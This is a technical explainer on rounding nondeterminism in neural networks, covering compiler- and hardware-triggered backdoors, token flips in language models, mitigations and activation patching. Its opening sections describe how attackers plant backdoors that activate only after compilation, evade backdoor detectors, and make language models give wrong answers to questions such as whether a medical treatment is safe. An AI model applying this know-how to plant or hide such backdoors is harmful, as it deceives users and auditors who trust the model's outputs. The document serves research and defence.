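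The attack magnifies the small numerical difference between the original and compiled models inside the network, so the final scores don't need to be nearly tied. The attacker adds a small patch to an image, which drives some early activations to unusually high values. Suppose one of them is 5 in the original model and 5.0000005, one ULP more, in the compiled model. If the network subtracts 5 and then applies ReLU, the result is zero in the original model and a tiny positive number in the compiled one. Without the patch, the activation is well below 5, so the result is zero in both. The attacker trains the later layers to turn the tiny positive number into a chosen label.

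After compilation, the patch produced the chosen label for 96.6% to 100% of images across six image classifiers, three compilers, and both CPUs and GPUs. Before compilation, it did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors scored the models similarly to clean ones. This attack applies to any image that carries the patch, whereas an attack that uses near-ties applies only to images the attacker chose in advance.

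It also seems to survive fine-tuning better. On two CIFAR-10 networks, fine-tuning cut the success rate from 100% to 24% and 18%, where chance is 10%. On a CIFAR-100 network, the rate fell to 5%, where chance is 1%. The two papers fine-tuned their models differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is plausible because fine-tuning has to undo behaviour that the later layers learned, rather than just move one image out of a narrow gap.

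Chen and colleagues also searched for inputs with nearly equal top logits in 100 popular image models that had not been tampered with. In 31 of the models, they found inputs whose label changed when the model was compiled. These inputs resemble Chimera examples more than backdoors, since the search changes the input, not the boundary. In a related test on three smaller networks, such inputs still existed after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moves the boundary, but a new search can find inputs near the new boundary.

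Both approaches also work on language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, 2026) attacked four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a medical treatment is safe. In one attack, they adjusted the weights until the right and wrong tokens almost tied for a chosen prompt. On the model where they tested this step alone, it succeeded 62.5% of the time, close to the 56% for ViT.

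Their other attack magnifies rounding differences inside the model, much as the patch does. With PyTorch's Inductor compiler, the trigger produced the wrong answer in about 90% of cases on average, while the uncompiled models still answered correctly in 93%. But the trigger is a set of optimised vectors that the attacker appends to the prompt's vectors, so someone who can only type text couldn't enter it directly.

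Wang and colleagues recommend checking the compiled model's answers against the uncompiled model's. Checking every live request should catch both attacks, but the user then has to run the slower model as well and loses most of the benefit of compiling.

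## How often does rounding change a language model's next token?

Near-ties occur in a language model's output without an attacker, whereas an attacker on an image classifier has to search for an image near the boundary or move the boundary to the image. This is because one answer from a language model can take thousands of token choices, each with its own margin.

### One flip changes the rest of the text

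Once two runs of greedy decoding pick different tokens, they continue from different texts, and the later differences no longer come from rounding alone.

Thinking Machines used ordinary kernels to collect 1,000 responses from a large Qwen3 model to the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman. The first 102 tokens were the same in every response. At the 103rd, 992 responses had "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 had "New York City". The full responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts.

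Suppose the margin between the top two tokens is g in one run, and rounding makes the gap between the same two tokens smaller by Δ in another. The runner-up overtakes if

Δ > g.

The shift therefore changes the next token only if it is larger than the margin and in the direction that narrows it.

In a BF16 example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, a logit gap of 0.125. In another run, the two tokens were nearly tied at 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model wrote "have". BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a change of one ULP in one of them would explain the flip.

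Rounding can also change the choice to a token ranked below second, but this is rare in most models. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared text generated in batches of different sizes. For four of their five models, 94% to 99% of flips were between the top two candidates. For the fifth, a reasoning model, 70% were.

### Effects on benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how such flips affect benchmark results. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The effects were largest in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

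On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, this model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which means the best and worst set-ups differed by at least 17 points. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In FP32 both standard deviations were zero. The BF16 figures are standard deviations, although the paper's summary describes them as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens.

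AIME'24 is an extreme case, because a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16, although more than 90% of its answers diverged at some token. In FP32, 2.2% of its answers diverged.

### How many decisions are nearly tied

Yuan and colleagues attribute the flips to small gaps between the leading tokens. Cooper and colleagues measured how common such gaps are and how far rounding moves them. They ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions, using an A100, an L40S and an H100 GPU. They compared the runs only up to the first differing token, so the GPUs were continuing the same text.

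The margins are in nats, the unit for differences between natural logarithms of probabilities. A margin of 1 nat means the top token is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the runner-up, and a margin of 0.1 nats means it is about 1.1 times as probable. The margin in nats equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, because softmax preserves that difference.

Most of the 2.6 million decisions were not close, and the median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. But about 1% of the margins were below 0.1 nats, and about 1 in 10,000 were below 0.001. Below 0.1 nats, the share of decisions was roughly proportional to the gap:

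share of margins below x ≈ ρ · x,

where the density ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat.

Cooper and colleagues then measured how far the margin at the same position shifted from one GPU to another. They compared ordinary BF16 with two methods that store the weights in BF16 but compute in FP32. One is Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast. The other, which Cooper and colleagues developed, also fixes the order of addition.

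| | BF16 | FP32 computation (LayerCast) | FP32 with fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median shift, A100 and L40S | 0.063 nats for all pairs together | 0.000018 nats | 0 |
| Median shift, H100 and either of the others | (same figure) | 0.000036 nats | 0.000008 nats |
| Problems whose text diverged between any two GPUs | 31–100% | 0–0.51% | 0–0.08% |
| Average position of the first difference | token 65–208 | token 187–3,551 | token 671 (one problem) |

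The ranges cover 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In BF16, running the same model twice on one GPU also produced different text in up to 25% of comparisons, because the requests were batched differently.

The margins at the first differing token support the flip condition. Their median was 0.125 nats in BF16 and between 0.00001 and 0.00007 with LayerCast, so flips happened at much smaller margins when the shifts were smaller. Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, also found flips concentrated at small margins in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. They changed the batch size, the padding or the number of tokens processed at once, and recorded 296 first differing tokens. All had a margin of 0.375 or less, and 39% were exact ties in BF16.

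Differences in the prompt can also make texts diverge. The prompt for one of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested normally includes the current date. When a test ran past midnight, the change of date raised the apparent divergence between GPUs by up to 38 percentage points, so the researchers kept the date constant.

### From one decision to a whole answer

The distribution of margins and the size of the shifts together give an estimate of how often flips occur. Cooper and colleagues treat the two as independent and write the probability of a flip at one token as

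p = ½ × average over shifts of [share of margins smaller than |Δ|].

The factor of one half is there because only one direction of shift narrows the gap. The probability that an answer of L tokens contains at least one flip is then

1 − (1 − p)^L.

We can assume a density of 0.1 per nat and an answer of 1,000 tokens, and roughly approximate every shift by the median shift.

- **BF16.** The share of margins below 0.063 nats is 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.0063, so p is about 0.00315. Over 1,000 tokens, the probability of divergence is 1 − 0.99685^1000, or about 96%.
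- **FP32 computation.** With a shift of 0.000018 nats, p is 0.0000009, and the probability over 1,000 tokens is about 0.09%. With the H100's shift of 0.000036 it is about 0.18%.

In BF16, rounding would change a single-token answer in only about 0.3% of cases. Length therefore explains much of why rounding changes most long texts from a language model but rarely changes a classifier's label.

The median is a crude substitute for the average shift that the formula requires, because a few large shifts can raise the average well above the median. With p at 0.00315, the first flip would come after about 320 tokens on average. Cooper and colleagues measured 65 to 208 tokens, which suggests that the average shift is larger than the median, although short answers can also lower the measured figures because they end before a late flip could occur.

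The formula was fairly accurate with the full distributions. In 18 cases where between 0.08% and 100% of problems diverged, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. One possible reason for the overestimate is that near-ties cluster in certain texts. Several flips in one text count as a single divergence, so the same number of flips affects fewer texts when they are clustered.

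*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) separately derives the same rule for shifts caused by compressing a model. It proves that, for small random shifts, the flip rate approaches half the density of margins at zero multiplied by the average size of the shift. Tokens outside the top two contribute much less, because three tokens are rarely nearly tied.

Models can differ in both parts of the formula. *Beyond Reproducibility* compared four models and found that rounding moved their token probabilities by similar amounts. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and very small near 0 or 1, because the same shift in a logit hardly changes a probability that is already extreme. The paper concludes that models differ in stability mainly because of their token probabilities and the length of their answers. Chu and colleagues' measurements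 suggest that this doesn't hold for every model. When the batch size changed, the largest change among the top 50 logits had a median of 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B but 1.66 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why more precision doesn't rule flips out

The share of predictions in which the top two tokens' scores differ by less than a given gap is proportional to that gap, even for very small gaps. Reducing the shifts in the scores from rounding by a factor of ten therefore makes flips about ten times rarer without eliminating them.

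Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often rounding changes the next token for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For 32,640 next-token decisions, they compared the result of processing the text alone with the result of processing it in a batch of 32.

| Format | Standard deviation of the shift | Smallest non-zero shift | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.084 | 0.0625 | 320 |
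| FP16 | 0.0105 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0.00000095 | 0 |

From BF16 to FP16, the shifts became eight times smaller, exactly the difference in ULP, and flips became seven times rarer. From FP16 to FP32, the standard deviation of the shifts fell by a factor of about 870. If flips fell by the same factor, one would expect only 0.05 among the 32,640 decisions, so finding none doesn't show that FP32 is free of them. That expected rate is about 1.6 flips per million decisions, close to the 0.9 per million in the worked example for FP32.

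Only identical arithmetic removes flips completely. If two runs produce the same bits, Δ is zero, and even an exact tie has the same outcome as long as both runs break ties by the same rule.

Identical results can also occur by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that changing the batch size shifted the margin in about 54% of decisions with 256-token texts, but in none with 512-token texts. At 512 tokens, the library had apparently selected kernels that added numbers in the same order for the batch sizes tested. A measured flip rate is hard to interpret without the text length and batch size, and a test at one length may miss the problem.

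### Computing in FP32

Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 because it stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. In their tests of LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged across the set-ups.

Reports differ on how much LayerCast slows inference. The project's web page, *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes the slowdown as modest. Chu and colleagues timed LayerCast on an NVIDIA A6000 and found that it took 133% longer than BF16 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 350% longer for models with 7 to 14 billion. Cooper and colleagues attribute part of the delay to memory use. When a model generates text one token at a time, the GPU spends most of its time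 reading weights from memory, and LayerCast writes a temporary FP32 copy of each weight matrix, which the GPU then has to read at full width.

### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size, which makes their rounding errors repeatable. The errors are no smaller, because the kernels still use the BF16 format. Thinking Machines estimates that its batch-invariant matrix multiplication is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. In its test, a server processed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention.

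Cooper and colleagues' kernels, which avoid tensor cores, also fix the order of addition across GPUs. They divide every long sum into pieces based on the size of the matrices, not the number of cores on the chip. They sum each piece separately, then add the results in a set order. The kernels convert weights to FP32 only inside the processor, so the GPU reads half as many bytes as with LayerCast. Complete test runs were 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than with LayerCast.

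Without tensor cores, the matrix products took about 2.4 times as long as the same kernels using TF32 tensor cores when generating tokens, and 5.6 times as long when processing a prompt. The fixed order covers only the matrix products in the model's linear layers. On one benchmark, one of 381,426 decisions still flipped, and that flip came from an attention layer that used an ordinary kernel.

A less ambitious option is to keep the shape of the calculation constant. Many systems use speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens and the model checks them all in one pass. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same text as ordinary decoding. In BF16, Khan and R found that checking four guessed tokens at a time changed 60% of texts within 128 tokens, because a pass over several tokens uses different kernels from a pass over one. When they padded every pass to five tokens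 with dummy tokens, the text was the same with and without guessing for all 100 prompts. Padding didn't increase the number of passes, but it added arithmetic to each ordinary step. The fixed-width text still differed from ordinary one-token decoding on 66 of the 100 prompts.

### Rechecking only the close decisions

Most decisions have too large a margin to need rechecking. Chu and colleagues found that changing the batch size flipped only 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. Their system, MarginGate, runs the model normally in BF16 and measures the margin at every step. If the margin is below a threshold, the system recomputes that step with fixed-order kernels. If the token changes, it also corrects the matching entry in the key-value cache, where the model stores vectors for earlier tokens so attention can reuse them.

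They raised the threshold for each model until every text in their test matched the reference. The table shows how much longer generation took than with ordinary BF16 and compares MarginGate with LLM-42, a system that rechecks every token.

| Model | LLM-42 | MarginGate | Share of steps MarginGate rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +69.9% | +9.3% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +64.6% | +29.0% | 18.6% |
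| Qwen2.5-7B | +50.7% | +49.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +47.5% | +23.9% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +72.0% | +84.5% | 49.5% |

For the reasoning model, rechecking half the steps took longer than rechecking all of them with LLM-42. Much of the rechecking is needed to make the last few texts match. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.5 made 97.5% of texts match and required rechecking only 4.1% of steps, but the threshold had to rise to 4.0 for all texts to match.

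Khan and R's results cast doubt on whether correcting one cache entry is enough in general. They also rechecked tokens with small margins, but the recheck read cache entries that earlier, wider passes had written. Of 100 texts, 58 still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without rechecking. Even when Khan and R rechecked exactly the tokens that were wrong, 49 differed. The rounding errors stored in the cache were about as large as those in the pass that the recheck was meant to correct. Rebuilding the generated part of the cache before each recheck made all 100 texts match, but took 7.2 passes per token instead of one.

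Chu and colleagues judged such a rebuild unnecessary because the errors in the cache didn't grow before a flip, but errors that stay constant can still change the result of a near-tie. The two experiments used different models and compared different ways of running them, which may explain their different outcomes. MarginGate's prototype also goes back and regenerates text after a mismatch, which may repair more of the cache than the design requires.

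A check that takes less compute is meant to reduce flips rather than eliminate them. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU and found that 49% to 100% of texts diverged. They then recomputed just the final logits in FP32 whenever the margin was below 0.001. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more.

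### Training for larger margins

The flip formula also suggests reducing the density of near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

max(0, m − margin).

The penalty is zero once the margin reaches m, which is twice the 99.9th percentile of measured rounding shift sizes. The factor of two allows for the top two logits moving towards each other.

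They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on school-level mathematics problems, with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced flips by 35%, from 197 to 128, and the share of texts that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%. If flips occur independently, 35% fewer of them should bring the share of diverging texts down to about 39.5%, close to the measured 38.1%.

The method doesn't increase running time, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller values of m lowered accuracy by less, 1.3 to 2.4 points, but prevented fewer flips. The remaining flips had the same median margin as before, 0.125, because training doesn't change the hardware's rounding. A system like MarginGate would therefore still need about the same threshold. The benefit didn't extend to programming problems, and the method hasn't been tested on models with more than half a billion parameters.

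### When the final answer changes

Many flips change only the wording. Khan and R examined 192 pairs of differing texts in which the model named an option in a multiple-choice question, and the chosen option changed in only 2. The model may often have named its option before the first flip, in which case the flip couldn't have affected the choice.

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming tasks. Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in BF16 and FP16 for 26.2% of tasks, but the two programs either both passed or both failed their tests for 97.6%. For 19% of school-level mathematics problems, however, switching the format changed whether the model's final answer was correct.

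A simple model helps explain the difference. Suppose the two texts after a flip are independent attempts at the same problem, each correct with probability q. The probability that exactly one is correct is then 2q(1 − q), which is about 2% for an easy problem with q = 0.99 and 50% for a problem the language model solves half the time. Real continuations aren't fully independent because they share all the text before the flip, so a late flip should matter less than an early one.

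This may be why the effect was so large on AIME'24, where the problems are hard and a long chain of reasoning follows an early flip. A stable average score can also hide many changed answers, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 for a single greedy run, or sampling several answers per problem and reporting the average with error bars. Averaging makes the score more stable but doesn't make individual answers reproducible. With 64 sampled answers per AIME problem, the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy across six BF16 set-ups was 0.37 points.

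## How does activation patching show which layers cause a flip?

Two GPUs can round differently in almost every layer of a network, so when they give different answers to the same input, the difference could have started in any of them. Researchers use activation patching to find where. They save one layer's activation during one run, copy it into a second run, and record how the output changes. This method was first used to find the parts of a language model that matter for a prediction, and was later adapted to rounding.

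### From drug trials to networks

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a network, the input is like the drug, an internal activation is like the aspirin, and the output is like the disease.

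In one worked example, a language model continues the sentence "The nurse said that". It gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, the experimenter keeps "nurse" in the sentence but sets that neuron to the value it has when the input contains "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. The experimenter can compare the results directly because the same network can be run on both sentences.

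Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used three runs to study how GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, recalls facts:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves all its activations. The expected answer is "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
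3. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter restores one activation, at one layer and one token, to its clean value.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

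### Why comparing activations is not enough

It would be simpler to save the activations of both runs and look for the layers where they differ most. But a large difference may have no effect on the answer. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers, and the gap between the two leading logits depends on them through

1.8 × (first number) + 2.4 × (second number).

If the two numbers differ between GPUs by 0.004 and −0.003, the gap between the logits changes by 0.0072 − 0.0072 = 0. If they differ by 0.0006 and 0.0008, the gap changes by 0.003, even though the overall difference is only a fifth as large. A later ReLU can also erase a difference, as Schlögl and colleagues observed in image classifiers.

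The same problem occurs in trained language models. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, appended either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each of 300 questions. The activations of the two runs clearly diverged in the middle layers. But in both models where the test worked properly, copying one layer's activation from the correct run into the incorrect one did not consistently restore the correct answer, whichever layer Marín chose. The cause may be spread over many layers, or patching a single layer may have missed it.

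How much a layer adds to the output is not a reliable guide either. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. He ranked 64 components of each model by how much they added directly to the score, then by how much the score changed when their activations were replaced with those from a worse answer. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one test, the last feed-forward block added the most to the score but had almost no effect when patched, while patching the first block had the largest effect. One likely reason is that other parts of the network can compensate for a change to a late block, but nothing downstream can correct a change to an early one. Each test used a single pair of answers, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

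### One image on two GPUs

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues apply patching to the image classifiers they had altered so that a chosen image gets different labels on two GPUs. For a network with L layers, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the image through layers 1 to i on the first GPU.
2. Copy the resulting activation to the second GPU.
3. Run the remaining layers there and record the logits.
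4. Repeat this for different values of i.

Let a be the class that the first GPU predicts on its own, and b the class that the second GPU predicts. The output measure is the logit difference

δᵢ = logit of a − logit of b.

When i is 0, the whole network runs on the second GPU, so b has the higher logit and δ₀ is negative. When i is L, the whole network runs on the first GPU and δ_L is positive. The values from δ₀ to δ_L form a trace, and the answer changes between a and b wherever the trace crosses zero.

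This version needs no second sentence or added noise, because the two runs already differ through rounding. But the copy must preserve every bit and include everything the later layers use. ResNet and EfficientNet have shortcuts that carry an earlier activation around some layers, so an experimenter who copies an activation partway through those layers must also copy what the shortcut carries.

The ends of the trace can be used to check the software, since δ₀ and δ_L must match the ordinary results of the two GPUs bit for bit. Copying an activation back into the same GPU should also change nothing. Such checks matter because patching code can give false results. In a third model that Marín tested, patching appeared to restore the correct answer at every layer, and for some questions by 138% of the possible maximum. Marín concluded that the patching code was faulty for that model and excluded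 the result.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) also recommends the logit difference for patching in general. It reports that measuring the probability of the right answer can miss components that work against that answer. For a flip between a and b, the logit difference also ignores all the other classes, which affect the probabilities.

However, a trace can only change in steps of about one ULP of the logits. In BF16 these steps are so large that a trace could stay flat for many layers before jumping.

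### How the layers' effects add up

An activation carries the effects of all earlier layers, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress. The value δᵢ therefore reflects layers 1 to i together. To isolate layer i, we subtract the previous value:

cᵢ = δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁.

The two runs being compared have almost everything in common. In both, layers 1 to i − 1 run on the first GPU, and the layers after i run on the second. Only layer i moves from one GPU to the other, so cᵢ is the effect of moving it. When we add up these changes, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

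c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L = δ_L − δ₀.

The layers' effects thus account for the whole difference between the two GPUs. This is true of any network, however nonlinear, and it holds in floating-point arithmetic because subtracting two nearly equal floating-point numbers causes no rounding error.

The size of each change depends on two things. Layer i receives exactly the same activation in both runs, but the two GPUs compute slightly different outputs from it. We can call the difference between these outputs rᵢ. The later layers then turn rᵢ into a change in the logits, and the gradient gives an estimate:

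cᵢ ≈ (gradient of δ with respect to layer i's output) · rᵢ.

This applies the approximation that linked the decision margin to the distance from the boundary inside the network. A layer can have a large effect because the GPUs round very differently there, or because the output is very sensitive to changes at that layer. For example, a rounding difference of 0.0001 where the slope is 0.02 changes δ by 0.000002, and so does a rounding difference of 0.000001 where the slope is 2. The trace shows only the product, so separating the two causes requires measuring rᵢ as well.

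The estimate is less reliable for rounding than for larger changes because the gradient treats the later layers as smooth, although they round too. If one number in layer i's output changes by one ULP, many later sums may round differently, and their combined effect on the logits may be as large as the gradient's estimate. Jia and Rinard relied on such fluctuations to flip the classifications of verified images. The same fluctuations add some noise to each cᵢ. If the two GPUs produce identical bits for layer i, the rest of the calculation is also identical and cᵢ is exactly zero.

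### A trace with four layers

Suppose a network has four layers and produces this trace, in millionths:

| Layers on the first GPU | Layers on the second GPU | Logit difference δ | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 4 | −3 | – | b |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | +1 | +4 | a |
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0 | −1 | tie |
| 1 to 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | b |
| 1 to 4 | none | +2 | +3 | a |

Layers 1 and 4 move the logits 7 millionths towards class a, and layers 2 and 3 move them 2 millionths back. The four changes add up to +5, the distance from −3 to +2. If we ignore their signs, they add up to 9.

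The trace crosses zero three times, so no single layer causes the flip. Moving only layer 1 from the second GPU to the first changes the answer from b to a. With layers 1 to 3 on the first GPU, the answer is b again, and moving layer 4 as well changes it back to a. Reporting how much each layer contributed is more informative than naming the layer where the trace first crosses zero.

### Traces of three image classifiers

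Möller and colleagues show example traces from backdoored versions of a Vision Transformer (ViT), ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, with activations copied from an A100 to an H100.

In ViT, the first layer accounts for most of the shift from one class to the other. This layer, the model's only convolution, cuts the image into 32-by-32-pixel squares and turns each into a vector. Möller and colleagues report that it introduces the largest deviations. One possible reason is that the GPUs use a lower-precision number format, such as TF32, for the convolution than for the other layers. Repeating the trace with TF32 turned off would test this.

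In ResNet and EfficientNet, no single layer dominates. Möller and colleagues compare the traces to a random walk that occasionally crosses the boundary. Each layer moves the logit difference slightly up or down, and the accumulated changes cause the flip. Both networks consist mainly of convolutions, which different GPUs may compute with different algorithms, so numerical differences can arise in many layers.

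Möller and colleagues rescaled each trace to run between −1 and +1, so the traces show only the shape of the change, not whether the deviations are larger in ViT or ResNet.

If the first layer causes most of a disagreement between two GPUs, running that layer with the same order of addition and the same arithmetic on both would remove most of the disagreement. In ResNet and EfficientNet, this repair would have to cover many layers. Even in ViT, repairing the first layer might not prevent the flip, because the image is so close to the boundary that small deviations in the remaining layers could still change the answer.

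### Does ViT's first layer differ between the A100 and the H100?

Another statement in the same paper seems to contradict the ViT result. When Möller and colleagues combine the traces of many backdoored models, they report no measurable difference in ViT's convolution between the H100 and the A100 or A40. But this layer dominates the example traces, which also compare an A100 with an H100. If the two GPUs computed the layer identically, its change c₁ would be exactly zero, however sensitive the rest of the network was. The two statements can't both be true of the same pair of GPUs running the same software.

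According to an appendix, the first layer differs on some pairs of GPUs and is identical on others. The appendix cites the combined results as evidence, but those cover only two pairs, the A100 with the H100 and the A40 with the H100, so the layer should differ on one pair and agree on the other. If the example traces are labeled correctly, the A100 and H100 are the pair that differs, and the statement about identical results should mention only the A40. This inference would be easy to check by running the convolution alone on each GPU and comparing the bits.

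Two GPUs could agree on ViT's convolution but not on those in ResNet and EfficientNet because a backend chooses its algorithm partly by the shape of the data, and ViT's convolution has an unusual shape. It processes squares of the image that don't overlap, so it amounts to one ordinary matrix product, while the filters in the other two networks mostly slide across the image in small steps.

The attack works on both GPU pairs, whichever one is identical, because small deviations in the linear and attention layers are enough to cause a flip. The trace identifies the layers where rounding differs between two particular GPUs, but different layers can cause the same flip on another pair.

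### Reversing the direction

The trace also depends on which GPU runs the first part of the network. Suppose we reverse the four-layer example, so that the early layers run on the second GPU and the later ones on the first. The trace must now start at +2 and end at −3. In the simplest case, each layer has the same effect as before with the opposite sign, so the changes are −4, +1, +1 and −3. The trace is then

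+2, −2, −1, 0, −3.

It crosses zero once, compared with three times in the original direction, although every layer's contribution is the same size. The number of crossings and the layer where the first one occurs therefore depend partly on the order in which the experimenter moves the layers.

In general, the contributions can change as well. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that works only if two earlier components, A and B, both work. Restoring A in a run where both fail changes nothing, because B still fails, but disabling A in a run where both work breaks the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring A repairs the output and disabling A has no effect. Restoring an activation therefore tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and disabling it tests whether it is necessary. They also describe backup components, which become active when another part fails.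 In one published case, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original part looked less important than it was.

These interactions should matter less for rounding than for changes to a prompt. Over very short distances, the smooth part of a network is almost linear, and in a linear system each layer's effect is the same whatever the other layers do. Vig and colleagues found only modest interactions even when they changed a whole word. They patched attention heads one at a time and added up the effects. The total differed from the effect of patching all the heads at once by 0.7% to 11.3%.

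The rounding noise from later layers doesn't follow this linear rule and usually differs in the other direction. Tracing in both directions would be an easy check, since it only doubles the number of runs. A layer with a similar effect in both traces is a more credible cause than one that stands out in only one.

### Changes without their signs

To compare many backdoored models, Möller and colleagues take the absolute value of each layer's change and add up these values over the models:

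Δᵢ = sum over target images of |δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁|.

Without the absolute values, a layer that pushed strongly towards class a for one image and class b for another could appear to have no effect. Because absolute values remove the direction of the effect, the measure shows how much a layer moves the logits, but not whether it helps or hinders the flip.

The layers' absolute changes also no longer add up to the difference between the two GPUs. If 16 layers each move the logits by one millionth in a random direction, the absolute changes total 16 millionths. But most of the movement cancels out, as in any random walk, so the two ends of the trace are typically about 4 millionths apart.

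The total also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the network. In the four-layer example, suppose the first layer's change of +4 consists of +6 in its first half and −2 in its second. Counting the halves separately raises the absolute total from 9 to 13, although the network and the two GPUs are the same. Comparing totals between ViT and ResNet would therefore be misleading. Comparing two pairs of GPUs on the same network, divided the same way, avoids this problem.

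### Models chosen because they flip

All these traces come from models in which the attack succeeded. Möller and colleagues tried 256 versions of a model in each round of the attack and stopped once one of them flipped. This selection can make the layers appear to work together even when they don't.

Suppose each of 16 layers moves the logit difference by one millionth, towards class a or class b with equal probability, and the image flips only if the total movement towards a is at least 8 millionths. At least 12 of the 16 layers must then push towards a, which happens by chance in about 3.8% of versions, or about 10 out of 256. Someone who looked only at those versions would see at least three quarters of the layers pushing towards a, even though each layer was equally likely to push either way. If the sizes of the changes also varied, the versions that flip would tend to have unusually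 large ones.

This limits what the traces reveal about ordinary models, but it doesn't undermine the trace of an individual model, whose changes still add up exactly to the difference between its two ends. It would be useful to also trace the versions that did not flip, or an unaltered model with ordinary photographs. The method still works when both GPUs give the same answer, because one can record the difference between the top two logits instead, and the layers' changes add up in the same way.

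### Patched states that no normal run produces

Patching can also mislead if it puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, because the network may then behave abnormally. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they corrupted sentences with random noise, as Meng and colleagues did. They compared noise with the gentler method of replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the feed-forward blocks was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In a smaller model, noise made an attention head that normally helps with a task appear to hinder it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms, but they call their evidence tentative.

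Cross-hardware patching largely avoids this problem because the copied activation is one that the first GPU produces in normal use, and it differs from the second GPU's own activation only by rounding. Nadaf's software flags patched activations that lie unusually far from normal ones, and a check like this would probably not flag these.

The combined calculation is artificial. Neither GPU alone computes the values between δ₀ and δ_L, so a crossing in the middle of the trace is not a flip that a user of either GPU would see. Users could see such a flip if a service ran the early layers of a large model on one kind of GPU and the later layers on another. The label could then depend on where the service split the model.

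## Where do numerical deviations build up in language models?

Rounding errors in a language model can build up from layer to layer, as in an image classifier, but also along the text, because the model saves some intermediate results for each token and reads them again at every later token. A rounding error from early in the text can therefore affect a choice hundreds of tokens later.

### A flip that began in the first attention layer

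Cooper and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on school-level mathematics problems using their fixed-order kernels, and traced the one remaining flip to a single token. On the A100 and the L40S, the top option for that token led the second by 0.0000038 nats. On the H100 the two options tied exactly, and the software broke the tie by choosing the token with the lower number in the vocabulary.

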